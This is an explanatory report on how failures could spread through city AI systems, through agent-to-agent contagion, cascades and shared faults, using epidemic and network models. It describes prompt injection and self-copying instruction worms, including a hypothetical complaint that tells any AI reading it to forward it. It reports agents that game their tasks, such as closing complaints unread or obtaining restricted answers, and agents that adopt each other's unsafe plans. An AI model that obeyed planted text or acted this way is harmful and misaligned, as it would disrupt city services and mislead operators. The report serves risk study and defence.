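# How a failure in a city-wide AI system could spread: contagion between AI agents, people and infrastructure

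## What a city-wide AI system is, and three ways a failure in it can spread

A city-wide AI system is a collection of computer systems that use artificial intelligence to run or support services across a city, such as traffic signals, driverless taxis, emergency calls, water supply and permits. In most cities, different departments and companies bought or built these systems separately and at different times, but the systems share some of their data, users, AI models and suppliers. A fault in one system may stay there or spread to others through what they share.

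### What cities run in 2026

Hangzhou, in eastern China, comes closest to having a single city-wide system. The city launched its "City Brain" in 2016 to relieve traffic congestion and later extended it to parking, tourism, flood prevention and government services. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the United Nations' agency for cities, describes a central system that joins data from more than 50 departments. A 2020 city ordinance required departments to share data with each other, which had been optional. Wang co-founded City Brain and so has an interest in the report's claims of success, such as the claim that congestion stayed roughly flat while the number of cars grew by 65 percent. That interest gives less reason to doubt the report's description of how the system's parts connect.

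Version 3.0 followed in March 2025 and added DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) lists virtual assistants for household registration, medical insurance and sleep disorders, and a monitor that had issued 2,434 risk alerts on geological surveys. Since May 2026, the city has also used 15 robots to direct pedestrians and cyclists at downtown intersections, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

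Elsewhere, a system usually covers one task. Shanghai's police run an AI congestion model at 360 intersections and credit it with a 12.9 percent rise in average speed, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Private companies run the robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operated in 15 US cities in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put its fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. In California, its cars completed about 51,000 rides a day in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was operating or testing in 30 cities by October,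 according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

Emergency dispatch uses AI in at least one large US city, New Orleans, where the supplier Carbyne connected its AI agents to the software that dispatches first responders. This gives the agents the location of every active traffic accident. The company's co-founder told Método Viral that hundreds of callers reporting the same crash used to hold up people with other emergencies. Water plants and power grids mostly run on an older kind of automation called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which computers monitor and remotely operate pumps, valves and switches. Wang and colleagues mention joint control of transport and energy only as a future step.

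City offices have begun to adopt AI agents, which are language models that are given a task and tools and act over many steps with little supervision. Kyle, a Texas city of 75,000 people, uses one on 311, its non-emergency line (Route Fifty, *Growing Texas city turns to agentic AI to help with customer service*, 2025). Raleigh, North Carolina, wants to move from software that assists staff to agents that complete whole tasks (Cities Today, *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services*). AI assistants on residents' phones and home computers can also send requests to these offices.

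### How closely the systems connect

New York's AI tools are more loosely connected than most in this range. The city must publish a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) describes a selection of them, each with a separate job, such as matching photographs to service requests, assessing videos of idling cars or tutoring pupils in algebra. Judging by the descriptions, these tools do not exchange data, but several rely on the same commercial products. Five city offices used ChatGPT, the health department's internal tool relies on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two agencies used Microsoft's Copilot.

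Cities are also linked by shared suppliers. Kyle's 311 agent depends on Amazon's cloud and Salesforce's databases, according to Salesforce. Yang (2025) reported that Putuo District in Shanghai uses DeepSeek models to provide services. Hangzhou and Shanghai therefore use the same model family. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so each city can run its own copy on separate servers. If they do, a hardware failure in Hangzhou would not affect Shanghai, but a malicious text that misled the model in one city would have a good chance of misleading it in the other.

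Plans for city AI would connect its parts more tightly. Boston is testing a standard protocol that lets agents query the city's public datasets, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*. *The Agentic City*, from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, describes a future in which agents route residents' requests across agencies. Wang and colleagues go furthest, with a roadmap for moving from separate models for separate tasks to a single "city foundation model" that would underlie the specialised models in every field.

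### Contagion, cascade and shared fault

A failure spreads by contagion when each affected unit makes others fail or misbehave in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a resident's complaint contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to forward the complaint to every other department. The sanitation department's agent follows the line, the roads department's agent receives the complaint and does the same, and the number of affected agents grows with each round. Whether such an outbreak grows or dies out depends on the reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of new cases that each case causes.

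In a cascade, one unit's failure removes a service or shifts a load, causing dependent units to fail in turn. Newsday reported that Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway around San Francisco, stopped for several hours in May 2025 after a power outage disrupted its train control system. The disruption came from the loss of power, not from an infection in the control system.

A shared fault hits many units at once, without spreading from one to another, because they all rely on the same model, update, server or supplier. If OpenAI's service went down, ChatGPT would stop in all five New York offices within the same minute, even if the offices had never exchanged a message. Robotaxi fleets are vulnerable in the same way, as the stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan illustrated.

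Each of the three kinds of failure needs a different remedy. Operators can stop contagion by cutting the links between agents, filtering what passes along them, or making enough agents resistant. These measures don't help against a shared fault, because it doesn't spread through the links. Operators can protect against shared faults by using different models and suppliers, and by releasing an update to a few units before the rest. A city needs backup power, spare capacity and services that can run on their own for a while to protect against a cascade.

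A remedy for one kind of spread can also contribute to another. If a city disconnects its dispatch software to stop a malicious program from spreading, ambulances lose a service they depend on, which can start a cascade. A backup computer that runs the same software as the main one protects against a broken disk, but a bad update can still affect both.

In the first minutes, operators may not know which kind of failure they face, since all three look like many units failing in a short time. The order in which units fail can help tell them apart. Contagion follows the record of who contacted whom, a cascade follows the lines of supply, and a shared fault hits units that had no contact with each other. But a shared fault can look like contagion if a company sends a faulty update to its vehicles in batches, because the vehicles will then break down in waves, as in an epidemic.

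### Where spread begins and what carries it

The seed, the first fault or act from which spread begins, is often mundane. A failed network upgrade halted BART's trains from about 5 a.m. until after noon one day in September 2025, Newsday reported. Other software faults cause no trouble until an unusual load triggers them. An outsider can also plant a malicious instruction, and an agent can act unsafely without an attacker, for example by closing complaints unread because its task is to clear the backlog.

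Agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because their language model receives instructions and looked-up material in the same text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. The text begins with the agent's task and a description of its tools, such as those for searching a database, sending an email or changing a record. The model replies with a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces its next step. Any web page or resident's email the agent looks up is added in the same way. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read, and the model may treat it as one of its own instructions.

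A worm is a program or instruction that copies itself from one host to the next without a person's help. It can infect far more machines than it damages. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, was built to damage only those centrifuges, but by August 2010 there were reports of more than 90,000 infections in 115 countries, according to *Smart Cities*, a Places Journal extract from the 2013 book by Anthony Townsend, a researcher on cities and technology.

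A prompt injection becomes a worm when the planted text also tells the model to copy that text into whatever it writes. The copying continues only if an agent reads text from outsiders, follows the planted instruction, and can write somewhere that another agent reads. New York's youth department has a chatbot that handles about 2,100 requests a day. It gives only preset answers, so it cannot pass on a planted sentence. But it runs on Microsoft's Azure service and would probably fail if Azure did.

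A failure can spread most directly through messages between agents. Shared memory and files spread it more slowly but are harder to clean, since an agent may read an instruction in a common database weeks after another agent stored it there. Software updates can reach thousands of devices at once, with the maker's authority behind them. Stuxnet spread from machine to machine over device networks, but Townsend thinks someone probably carried it into Natanz on a USB stick, so he regards disconnecting from the internet as a stopgap.

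A failure can spread through physical dependence without a data connection. Flooding from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 cut the power to nearly 1,500 mobile-phone sites in and around New York, and according to Townsend, most phone towers had only four hours of battery. People can spread a failure too. In the same year, faulty juror-management software in Placer County, California, summoned 1,200 people to court on one day, and their cars jammed an interstate highway that presumably had no other link to the software.

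### From "buggy and brittle" cities to networks of agents

Townsend used the juror case in a wider argument that smart cities would be "buggy and brittle". They would be buggy because nobody can fully test so much interacting code, and brittle because so many services depend on a few others, including mobile networks, a handful of data centres and the GPS satellites. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, and that warnings and backups can add to the complexity that causes them.

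BART's failures of March 2006 were Townsend's main example from transport. According to BART's *About recent service interruptions*, the railway tested new control-centre software on a simulator and then installed it over a weekend. The software ran without trouble through the Monday morning rush but failed later that day and again on Tuesday, and staff halted the trains each time. On Wednesday, technicians worked on a backup system during service hours to speed up any future recovery. Computerwoche reported that this work overloaded a network switch and caused the longest of the three delays.

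Townsend attributes all three shutdowns to a software bug. BART blamed the new software for only two, and later attributed the switch failure to human error during a software update. If anything, this correction strengthens Perrow's point, because a safety measure did the most harm. But the case is weak evidence for failure across a whole city, since the shutdowns affected only one railway and nobody was injured.

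Townsend conceded that the internet's core had survived the attacks of September 2001 almost unscathed, and he thought hastier city projects would struggle to match the reliability of the automated transit of his day. In *Bugs and blackouts* (2015), he urged governments to stress-test digital infrastructure and to look beyond cybersecurity, because unstable interactions can do damage without an attacker. Most of his examples are cascades or shared faults, and the main case of contagion is Stuxnet. He was writing before language-model agents existed.

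Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, take up the agents. They sort failures by the agents' aims: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, when agents with different goals do; and collusion, when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to such failures:

- information that some agents have and others lack
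- network effects
- selection pressures, which can reward undesirable traits
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that arise only in a group
- new security weaknesses

Network effects are the most directly relevant to cities. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks faster, denser and, because software is easy to copy, larger. They describe three problems. First, errors can propagate. When they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The model is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026, but the experiment shows that errors can build up without an attacker. Second, connections can change as agents choose new partners or a developer's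 update connects and disconnects many applications at once, so a diagram a city drew when it bought its systems may soon be wrong. Third, agents that run on a few similar models share the same weaknesses, which can cause a shared fault across a city and also makes contagion easier.

They mainly argue that an agent can pass every test in isolation and still contribute to serious harm in a network. They classify these risks but don't estimate how likely they are, and they describe the multi-agent systems of early 2025 as rare and often tightly controlled.

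### The evidence available

No city has yet suffered a failure of this sort in full, so researchers must rely on partial evidence. Mathematical models give exact conditions under which an outbreak grows, but applying them to a city requires knowing how often its agents write to one another and how often a planted instruction works. Laboratory experiments can measure how often planted instructions work, but only for particular models in networks that the experimenters designed. City simulations add roads, power lines and residents, and their results depend on what the modellers assume about each. Hammond and colleagues think the basic difficulty is making a simulation faithful enough to predict anything and still simple enough to analyse.

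Incidents with AI agents show what agents do outside a planned experiment, though a company's network or a test environment differs from a city's services. Outages have affected passengers and patients in real cities, but they mostly involve cascades and shared faults, so we can learn little from them about contagion between agents.

A public map of the connections would narrow the gap, but even New York's list does not provide one. The list records what each tool does and how the agency bought it, which is enough to identify some shared suppliers but does not show which agents can write to which others.

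## The epidemic model of spread

Without a map of which agents can write to which others, nobody can predict how far a malicious instruction would travel through a particular city. Epidemiologists long lacked detailed data on who met whom, so they sorted a population into a few states and used equations to estimate how fast people moved from one state to the next. The same equations apply to contagion between AI agents, but not to a power cut or a faulty update.

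### States, rates and the threshold

A susceptible agent could follow the malicious instruction but has not yet received it. An exposed agent has received the instruction but has not acted on it. An infected agent acts on it and passes it on, and a recovered agent no longer does either.

The course of an outbreak depends heavily on whether recovered agents can be infected again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), recovery brings permanent immunity, as when an operator installs a filter that reliably blocks the instruction. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), recovery brings no immunity. For example, restarting an agent clears the instruction from its working text, but the agent can pick it up again from a shared database the next morning.

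*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) sets out the standard equations for epidemic spread. An infected agent infects others at rate β when nearly all of them are susceptible, and recovers at rate μ, so an infection lasts 1/μ on average. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate βsi − μi. Early on, s is close to 1, so the infected share grows or shrinks as e^((β−μ)t). It grows only if the reproduction number, R0 = β/μ, is above the epidemic threshold of 1.

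Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether agents gain immunity. With immunity, the number of susceptible agents falls until each case causes less than one new case on average, and the infection then dies out. The total share infected, S, satisfies S = 1 − e^(−R0·S), which gives about 80 percent for R0 = 2. Without immunity, the infection can persist indefinitely, with a share 1 − 1/R0 infected at any time, or 50 percent for R0 = 2. Adding the exposed state slows the growth but leaves R0 unchanged, unless some exposed agents reject the instruction before acting on it. Without immunity, the share 1 − 1/R0 then includes both exposed and infected agents, so fewer agents are acting on the instruction at any time.

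The threshold is sharp only in very large populations. As Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out, an infection with R0 above 1 can still die out by chance while there are few cases. In a city with 40 agents, several infections in a row could die out this way, and officials could wrongly conclude that the agents are resistant.

### Why hubs lower the threshold

These equations assume that every agent is equally likely to contact every other. Real networks have hubs, such as a 311 agent that writes to every department, and modellers describe them with a contact matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each agent. Each cell holds a 1 if the two agents are in contact and a 0 if they are not. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. If every agent has k contacts, the eigenvalue is k. If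 one hub is linked to 100 agents that have no other contacts, the eigenvalue is 10, although the average agent has only about two contacts.

In the standard approximation for recovery without immunity, the infection persists if β/μ, with β now measured per link, exceeds 1 divided by this eigenvalue. That threshold is 0.1 in the network with the hub and would be 0.5 if every agent had two contacts. The hub lowers the threshold because it is likely to catch the infection and infects many others, who can infect it again after it recovers.

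In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an infection that nodes could catch again after recovering. Their networks had up to 8.5 million nodes, most with few links and a few with a great many. They found no threshold. In a large enough network, even a very weak infection persisted, though at a very low level. With an average of six links per node and β/μ = 0.05, their formula gives about 0.25 percent of nodes infected. If every node had exactly six links, the threshold would be about 0.17 and the same infection would disappear.

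They thought this explained a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most viruses vanished within two months, but the survivors persisted at low levels for 6 to 14 months on average, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. A city should probably expect malicious text in its databases to behave similarly, since a fix can be available before every department has installed it.

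Later work corrected the theory. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) argued that, without immunity, the threshold also vanishes in large networks with much less extreme hubs, while with immunity it vanishes only in large networks with extreme hubs. This conflicts with *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), which claimed that the largest eigenvalue alone captures the network's effect on the threshold in every published model, with or without immunity. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) shows that, in the exact models, 1 over the eigenvalue is a lower bound on the threshold, and any finite network has a threshold above zero. An operator who keeps β/μ below the bound can expect an infection to die out, but an infection above it won't necessarily take hold. It may also stay close to the largest hubs without reaching much of the network,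 according to work that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues review.

*The structure and function of complex networks* notes that computer viruses normally spread over directed networks, in which one machine can reach another but not the reverse. The lower bound still holds for directed networks. If messages between agents flow only one way, with no loops, the largest eigenvalue is zero and an infection cannot circulate, though it can still reach every agent downstream of the one where it starts.

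### Final size and percolation

If agents become immune after infection, a modeller can find the final size of an outbreak without following it through time. The modeller randomly keeps or removes each link in the contact network, keeping it with the probability that the infection would cross it. The outbreak eventually reaches exactly those agents still connected to the first one infected. This makes the epidemic a percolation problem. As the probability of keeping a link rises, the connected clusters stay small until, at a critical value, one cluster spans a large part of the network.

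In *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), Newman calculated the critical probability of transmission above which a large outbreak becomes possible in a large random network. If contacts that would transmit the infection occur at rate r along a link and an infection lasts for time τ, the probability that it crosses the link is T = 1 − e^(−rτ). The critical value of T is the average of k divided by the average of k(k − 1), where k is the number of links an agent has.

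Squaring k gives hubs a large effect on the critical value. If every agent has four links, the critical value is 4/12, or about 33 percent. If instead 90 percent of agents have two links and 10 percent have 22, the average is still four, but the critical value falls to 4/48, or about 8 percent.

Newman's method treats transmission along each link as an independent coin toss, which is not quite right. An agent that stays infected for a long time is likely to infect all its partners, while one that recovers quickly may infect none, so the outcomes on an agent's links are correlated. Kenah and Robins showed in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* that Newman's method still gives the correct threshold and final size of an epidemic in his model. But when infections vary in length, it gives the wrong probability that an epidemic happens at all.

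Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) worked out the conditions more generally in *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*. Under the usual assumptions, the match is exact only if each agent's infection lasts a fixed time, which they consider rare in real epidemics. In networks with closed loops, the method can also misjudge which agents are most at risk. City officials could therefore use it to estimate how much of a network an outbreak might reach, but should be more careful about using it to choose which agents to protect. The method also gives no information about timing, which operators need in order to intervene.

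### Tencent's model of AI agents

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab (September 2026), applies these ideas to agents that go wrong without an attacker. The researchers propose that large failures can start from a rare accident, in which an agent on a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe plan, such as obtaining restricted answers instead of solving the problem. Other agents would hardly ever have come up with the plan themselves, but they adopt it when they receive it as work in progress.

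The epidemic model tracks infection by session, meaning one run of an agent with its own accumulated text. Infection does not change the language model's weights, so the same language model can be infected in one session and clean in another. Sessions recover when they correct themselves or when an operator isolates or resets them. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a reset session can be infected again.

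The model treats the arrival of a seed separately from its spread. If each decision has a small chance p of producing an unsafe plan, the chance of at least one seed in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Suppose a city has 1,000 agents that each make 100 decisions a day, and one decision in a million produces an unsafe plan. The chance of a seed is then about 10 percent over one day, 63 percent over ten and 95 percent over thirty. The assumption of independence is doubtful, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because agents that share a model or prompt may go wrong together.

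Spread also depends on d, the average number of handoffs an infected session makes before it recovers, and q, the probability that each recipient adopts the unsafe plan. The reproduction number is R0 = dq. If R0 is below 1, one seed leads to an average of 1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0) cases, including the seed.

When agents run on several different language models, one number for q is not enough. Wu and colleagues use a matrix with an entry for every pair of models, such as the average number of agents on model B that one infected agent on model A infects. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This method can reveal spread that tests of each model among its own copies would miss. Suppose an infected agent on A infects an average of four agents on B, and an infected agent on B infects an average of 0.5 agents on A, while neither infects agents on its own model. One case on A then leads to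 an average of two more on A two steps later, so R0 is the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

### A worked example

If an infected agent sends four handoffs an hour and operators take two hours to detect and stop it, it sends eight handoffs in that time (d = 8). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a city.

| Chance of adoption (q) | Hours until detection | Handoffs (d) | R0 | Result |
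|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | About 1.7 cases in all |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | A large outbreak reaches about 64% of agents |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | About 5 cases in all |

The 64 percent figure comes from the final-size formula, which assumes that the agents are well mixed and that recovery brings immunity. If reset agents can catch the plan again, as the Tencent model allows, the share of agents exposed or infected instead levels off at about 38 percent.

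Not every seed causes a large outbreak, even with R0 = 1.6. If handoffs happen at random moments and every infection lasts exactly two hours, about 64 percent of seeds cause one. If detection times instead vary widely around an average of two hours (an exponential distribution), only about 38 percent do, because many infections end before they have spread. Large outbreaks reach the same size in both cases. Kenah and Robins found that the percolation method misses this difference in probability, which here changes the risk of a large outbreak by a factor of nearly two.

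The example also shows why preventing seeds is not enough. If one seed appears every ten days and 64 percent of seeds take off, the city would have a large outbreak roughly every 16 days. Halving the rate of unsafe decisions would lengthen the interval to 31 days, while halving the detection time would bring R0 below 1 and stop large outbreaks. Wu and colleagues make the same general point that fewer seeds mean fewer chances for an outbreak but do not change R0.

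Finally, the spread depends on whom each agent writes to. Suppose each agent sends its eight handoffs to the same three partners and recovery brings immunity. Some handoffs then go to partners that already have the plan. With q = 0.2, the infection crosses each link with a probability of about 41 percent. This is below the critical value of 50 percent for a network with three links per agent, so an outbreak that would reach most of a well-mixed population dies out.

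### Networks that must be accurate as well as resistant

A city might limit contagion by cutting most of the links between its agents, but agents also use those links to check one another's work. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, asked when a network can be accurate and still resist the spread of a false claim.

The accuracy calculation assumes that each agent forms its own opinion, receives one from each neighbour and takes a majority vote. It also assumes that the opinions are independent and have the same probability of being right. A target accuracy then sets a minimum number of links per agent, k. The resistance calculation uses a model in which agents can reject or correct a claim. If each link exposes a neighbour to the claim τ times on average during an infection, and the neighbour adopts it with probability q each time,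 R0 is qτ times the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix.

In the central proof, every agent has at least k links, so the network's largest eigenvalue is at least k and R0 is at least qτk. If qτk is 1 or more, no network of that size can be both accurate enough and below the threshold. If qτk is less than 1, the best network is one in which every agent has exactly k links, if such a network exists.

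In their example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time and must reach 90 percent accuracy by voting. That takes 16 links per agent. With τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt the claim:

- With q = 1/6, even a network in which every agent is linked to every other stays below the threshold.
- With q = 1/3, the network works if every agent has the same number of links and that number is between 16 and 24.
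- With q = 2/3, no network meets both requirements.

This result assumes that every extra link adds exposure, as when an agent copies each message to all its partners. Niu and colleagues also prove that adding links does not change R0 in their model if each sender divides a fixed number of messages among its partners. The worked example above is closer to this second case, since an agent sends eight handoffs however many partners it has. A city therefore needs to know how its agents distribute their messages among partners before it can tell whether removing links would help.

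Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated outbreaks. The results broadly agreed with the theory, but the threshold was not sharp among 32 agents. With q = 1/3 and 16 links per agent, R0 was 0.64, and the claim still reached seven or more agents in 4.6 percent of runs. With 30 links per agent, R0 was 1.2, and the claim spread that far in 19.6 percent of runs.

They also tested six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. With two, four and five links per agent, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours accepted a planted false answer, which was a third of those exposed in each case. The test is weak evidence about how real agents behave, because the prompt showed a reliability score for each source and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions.

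The least realistic assumption for a city is that opinions are independent. Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so an extra neighbour improves accuracy less than it does in the proof but still adds exposure. The range of workable networks is probably narrower than in the example, and some accuracy targets may have no workable network.

### How far the analogy holds

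A message that spreads between AI agents can mutate at every handoff, because each agent may reword it. Rewording can weaken the infection. If it cut q from 0.2 to 0.1 after a few handoffs, R0 in the worked example would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and the outbreak would fade. Rewording can also strengthen the infection, because a new version may get past a filter that blocked the old one, and every agent behind that filter would then lose its immunity. Wu and colleagues account for part of this by letting q depend on how much of the plan survives the handoff and whether it includes a complete action.

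Contacts are less stable than in most disease models. People who feel ill often stay at home, while an attacker can instruct an agent to write to every department it can reach, and so has some control over d. Operators can cut a link in seconds, but only if they know it exists. Wu and colleagues transferred data between two supposedly separate test environments through a default network setting, without needing a shared folder.

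Agents also reason about the messages they receive, so q is not fixed. It may depend on who sent the message, what the agent was doing and whether it has heard the same thing from others. The more serious problem is that copies of one language model may all reason the same way. Suppose q = 0.2 because one malicious text in five works on every copy and the other four work on none. The average R0 is still 1.6, but four texts in five infect no agents, while the fifth has an R0 of 8 and reaches nearly all of them. Detection within an hour, which was enough in the worked example, would reduce that R0 only to 4, and the outbreak would still reach about 98 percent of a well-mixed population.

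A laboratory test of a single handoff is not enough to estimate R0. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents that received an unsafe plan carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 percent of runs. The tests supplied an artificial plan directly to the agent and recorded whether it acted, not whether it passed the plan on. The lower figure therefore cannot be used as q, the probability of transmission per handoff, and multiplied by eight handoffs to give an R0 of 3.2. The tests also did not measure how often agents in a working system contact one another or how soon someone stops them. Wu and colleagues treat R0 as something to estimate for each deployment, which would require a record of which session read which message and what it then did.

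## Cascades and shared faults

The epidemic model describes something that passes from one unit to the next, but a failure can also spread because one unit depends on another. If a substation fails, the water pump it powers stops, and filtering the pump's messages would not prevent this. To model such failures, researchers track what each unit needs in order to work and what happens to the others when it stops.

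### Load that moves elsewhere

Suppose three emergency call centres each handle 100 calls an hour and have capacity for 130. If one fails and its calls divide evenly between the other two, each of them receives 150 calls an hour and fails as well. Both would keep working if they had capacity for 150. In a city with eleven such centres, each would need capacity for only 110, because the ten remaining centres would share the failed centre's calls.

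*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) applies this idea to networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so a node with α = 0.2 can carry 20 percent more than its normal load. When a node fails, traffic switches to new shortest routes, which can run anywhere in the network, not just through the failed node's neighbours. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

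In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs, the failure of a random node usually did little damage. But when each node could carry only 20 percent more than its normal load, disabling one of the most heavily loaded nodes brought down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when nodes could carry twice their normal load, disabling such a node shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20 percent. Failures did not cascade in networks where every node had exactly three links, even with only 5 percent spare capacity.

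Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US power grid, where nodes vary fairly little in their number of links but a great deal in load. Disabling the best-connected nodes caused no large cascade, but disabling a single node with a very high load cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even at α = 1. City officials who look for critical systems by counting connections could therefore miss the one that carries the most traffic.

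### Units that fail when enough neighbours have failed

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each unit fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 18 percent, a unit with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20 percent. A unit with six neighbours fails only once two of them have failed. In the epidemic model, by contrast, each infected neighbour has a separate chance of passing on the infection.

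One failure can bring down much of a large network only if the units that fail when a single neighbour fails form a connected cluster spanning the network. This is another percolation problem. Once the cascade has run through that cluster, sturdier units may have several failed neighbours and fail too. In Watts's random networks, where a unit failed once at least 18 percent of its neighbours had failed, such large cascades could happen when units averaged between about one and six links. With fewer links, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread widely, and with more, most units have too many neighbours for one failure to bring them down.

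Extra links can therefore protect against this kind of cascade, while in the epidemic model they either help an infection spread or make no difference. But just below the upper limit, large cascades are rare and reach nearly the whole network. In 1,000 trials near that limit, Watts saw one cascade take down the whole network, while the other initial failures spread only a little way. Before that one trial, the network would have looked as safe as one that could never collapse. A city that has had hundreds of small faults therefore cannot conclude from that record alone that the next will stay small.

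Watts meant his model to cover fads and riots as well as power grids, but he noted that data on the sizes of real cascades were too scarce to test it. The model could also apply to AI agents that accept a claim only after several partners have repeated it. A test with only two such agents would find no transmission, although the claim could still spread through a group.

### Two networks that need each other

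Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled such a pair of networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). In their model, a node works only if its one partner in the other network works and the node still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

A city with six districts is enough to show how failures travel back and forth between substations and the computers that control them. Each district has one substation and one computer. Power lines connect the substations in a chain, in the order 3–2–4–5–6–1. Data links connect computer 1 to computers 2 and 3, computer 3 to computers 4 and 5, and computer 5 to computer 6. A fire then destroys substation 1.

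| Round | Fails because its partner failed | Fails because it is cut off | What still works in that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (substation 1 burns) | None | Substations 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| 2 | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computers 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| 3 | Substation 2 | Substation 3 | Substations 4, 5 and 6 |
| 4 | Computer 3 | Computer 4 | Computers 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Substation 4 | None | Substations 5 and 6 |

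The fire disabled four substations in the coupled system, but would have disabled only one if the substations had not needed the computers. A battery for computer 1 would have stopped the cascade at the start, because computer 2 would have kept its only data link. A battery for computer 3 instead would have saved only substation 4.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much random damage to one network a coupled pair can survive, for large, randomly wired networks with an average of k links per node. The pair collapses if the share of nodes left after the initial damage is below 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for a single network. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected cluster until 75 percent of its nodes have failed, while the coupled pair collapses after about 39 percent of the nodes in one network fail.

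The collapse is also abrupt. In a single network, the largest cluster shrinks smoothly towards nothing as the damage grows. In the coupled pair with four links per node, the largest cluster still contains about 31 percent of the nodes just above the critical point and disappears just below it. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which cascades near this point went through many rounds with little further loss before the cluster suddenly broke up. Operators who saw the losses level off could wrongly think that the cascade was ending.

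Hubs make a single network more robust to random damage, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, since a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. The pair is less fragile when fewer nodes depend on the other network. In one set of simulations, the collapse was abrupt when 80 percent of nodes did and gradual when only 10 percent did. Havlin and colleagues give emergency power supplies as an example of how to make some nodes independent.

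### The objection from power engineering

These models are topological, meaning they work mainly from a map of which nodes are connected, which leaves out the physical laws that electricity follows. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) pointed out in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* that many topological models pass a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, current redistributes over all the parallel paths, so the next line to overload may be far away.

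One study compared topological measures with a model of power flow in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. One measure, connectivity loss, is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with the size of the simulated blackout was only 0.477, and 0.21 when the initial failures were random. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10 percent of these connections still caused very large blackouts.

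The difference can mislead people about what to protect. In 2009, Wang and Rong used a topological model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded parts of the US grid could do disproportionate damage, and the claim drew attention from government and the press. In the simulations by Hines and colleagues, disabling ten nodes caused an average blackout of 5 percent when the nodes carried the least power, 20 percent when they were chosen at random, and 72 percent when they carried the most. The two studies measured load differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

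Part of the objection does not apply to Motter and Lai's model, which recalculates routes across the whole network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version in which links rather than nodes overload, and found that failures could jump to distant places in that version too. But the model assumes that flow takes the shortest route, which electric current does not, so it can still get the location of the next failure wrong.

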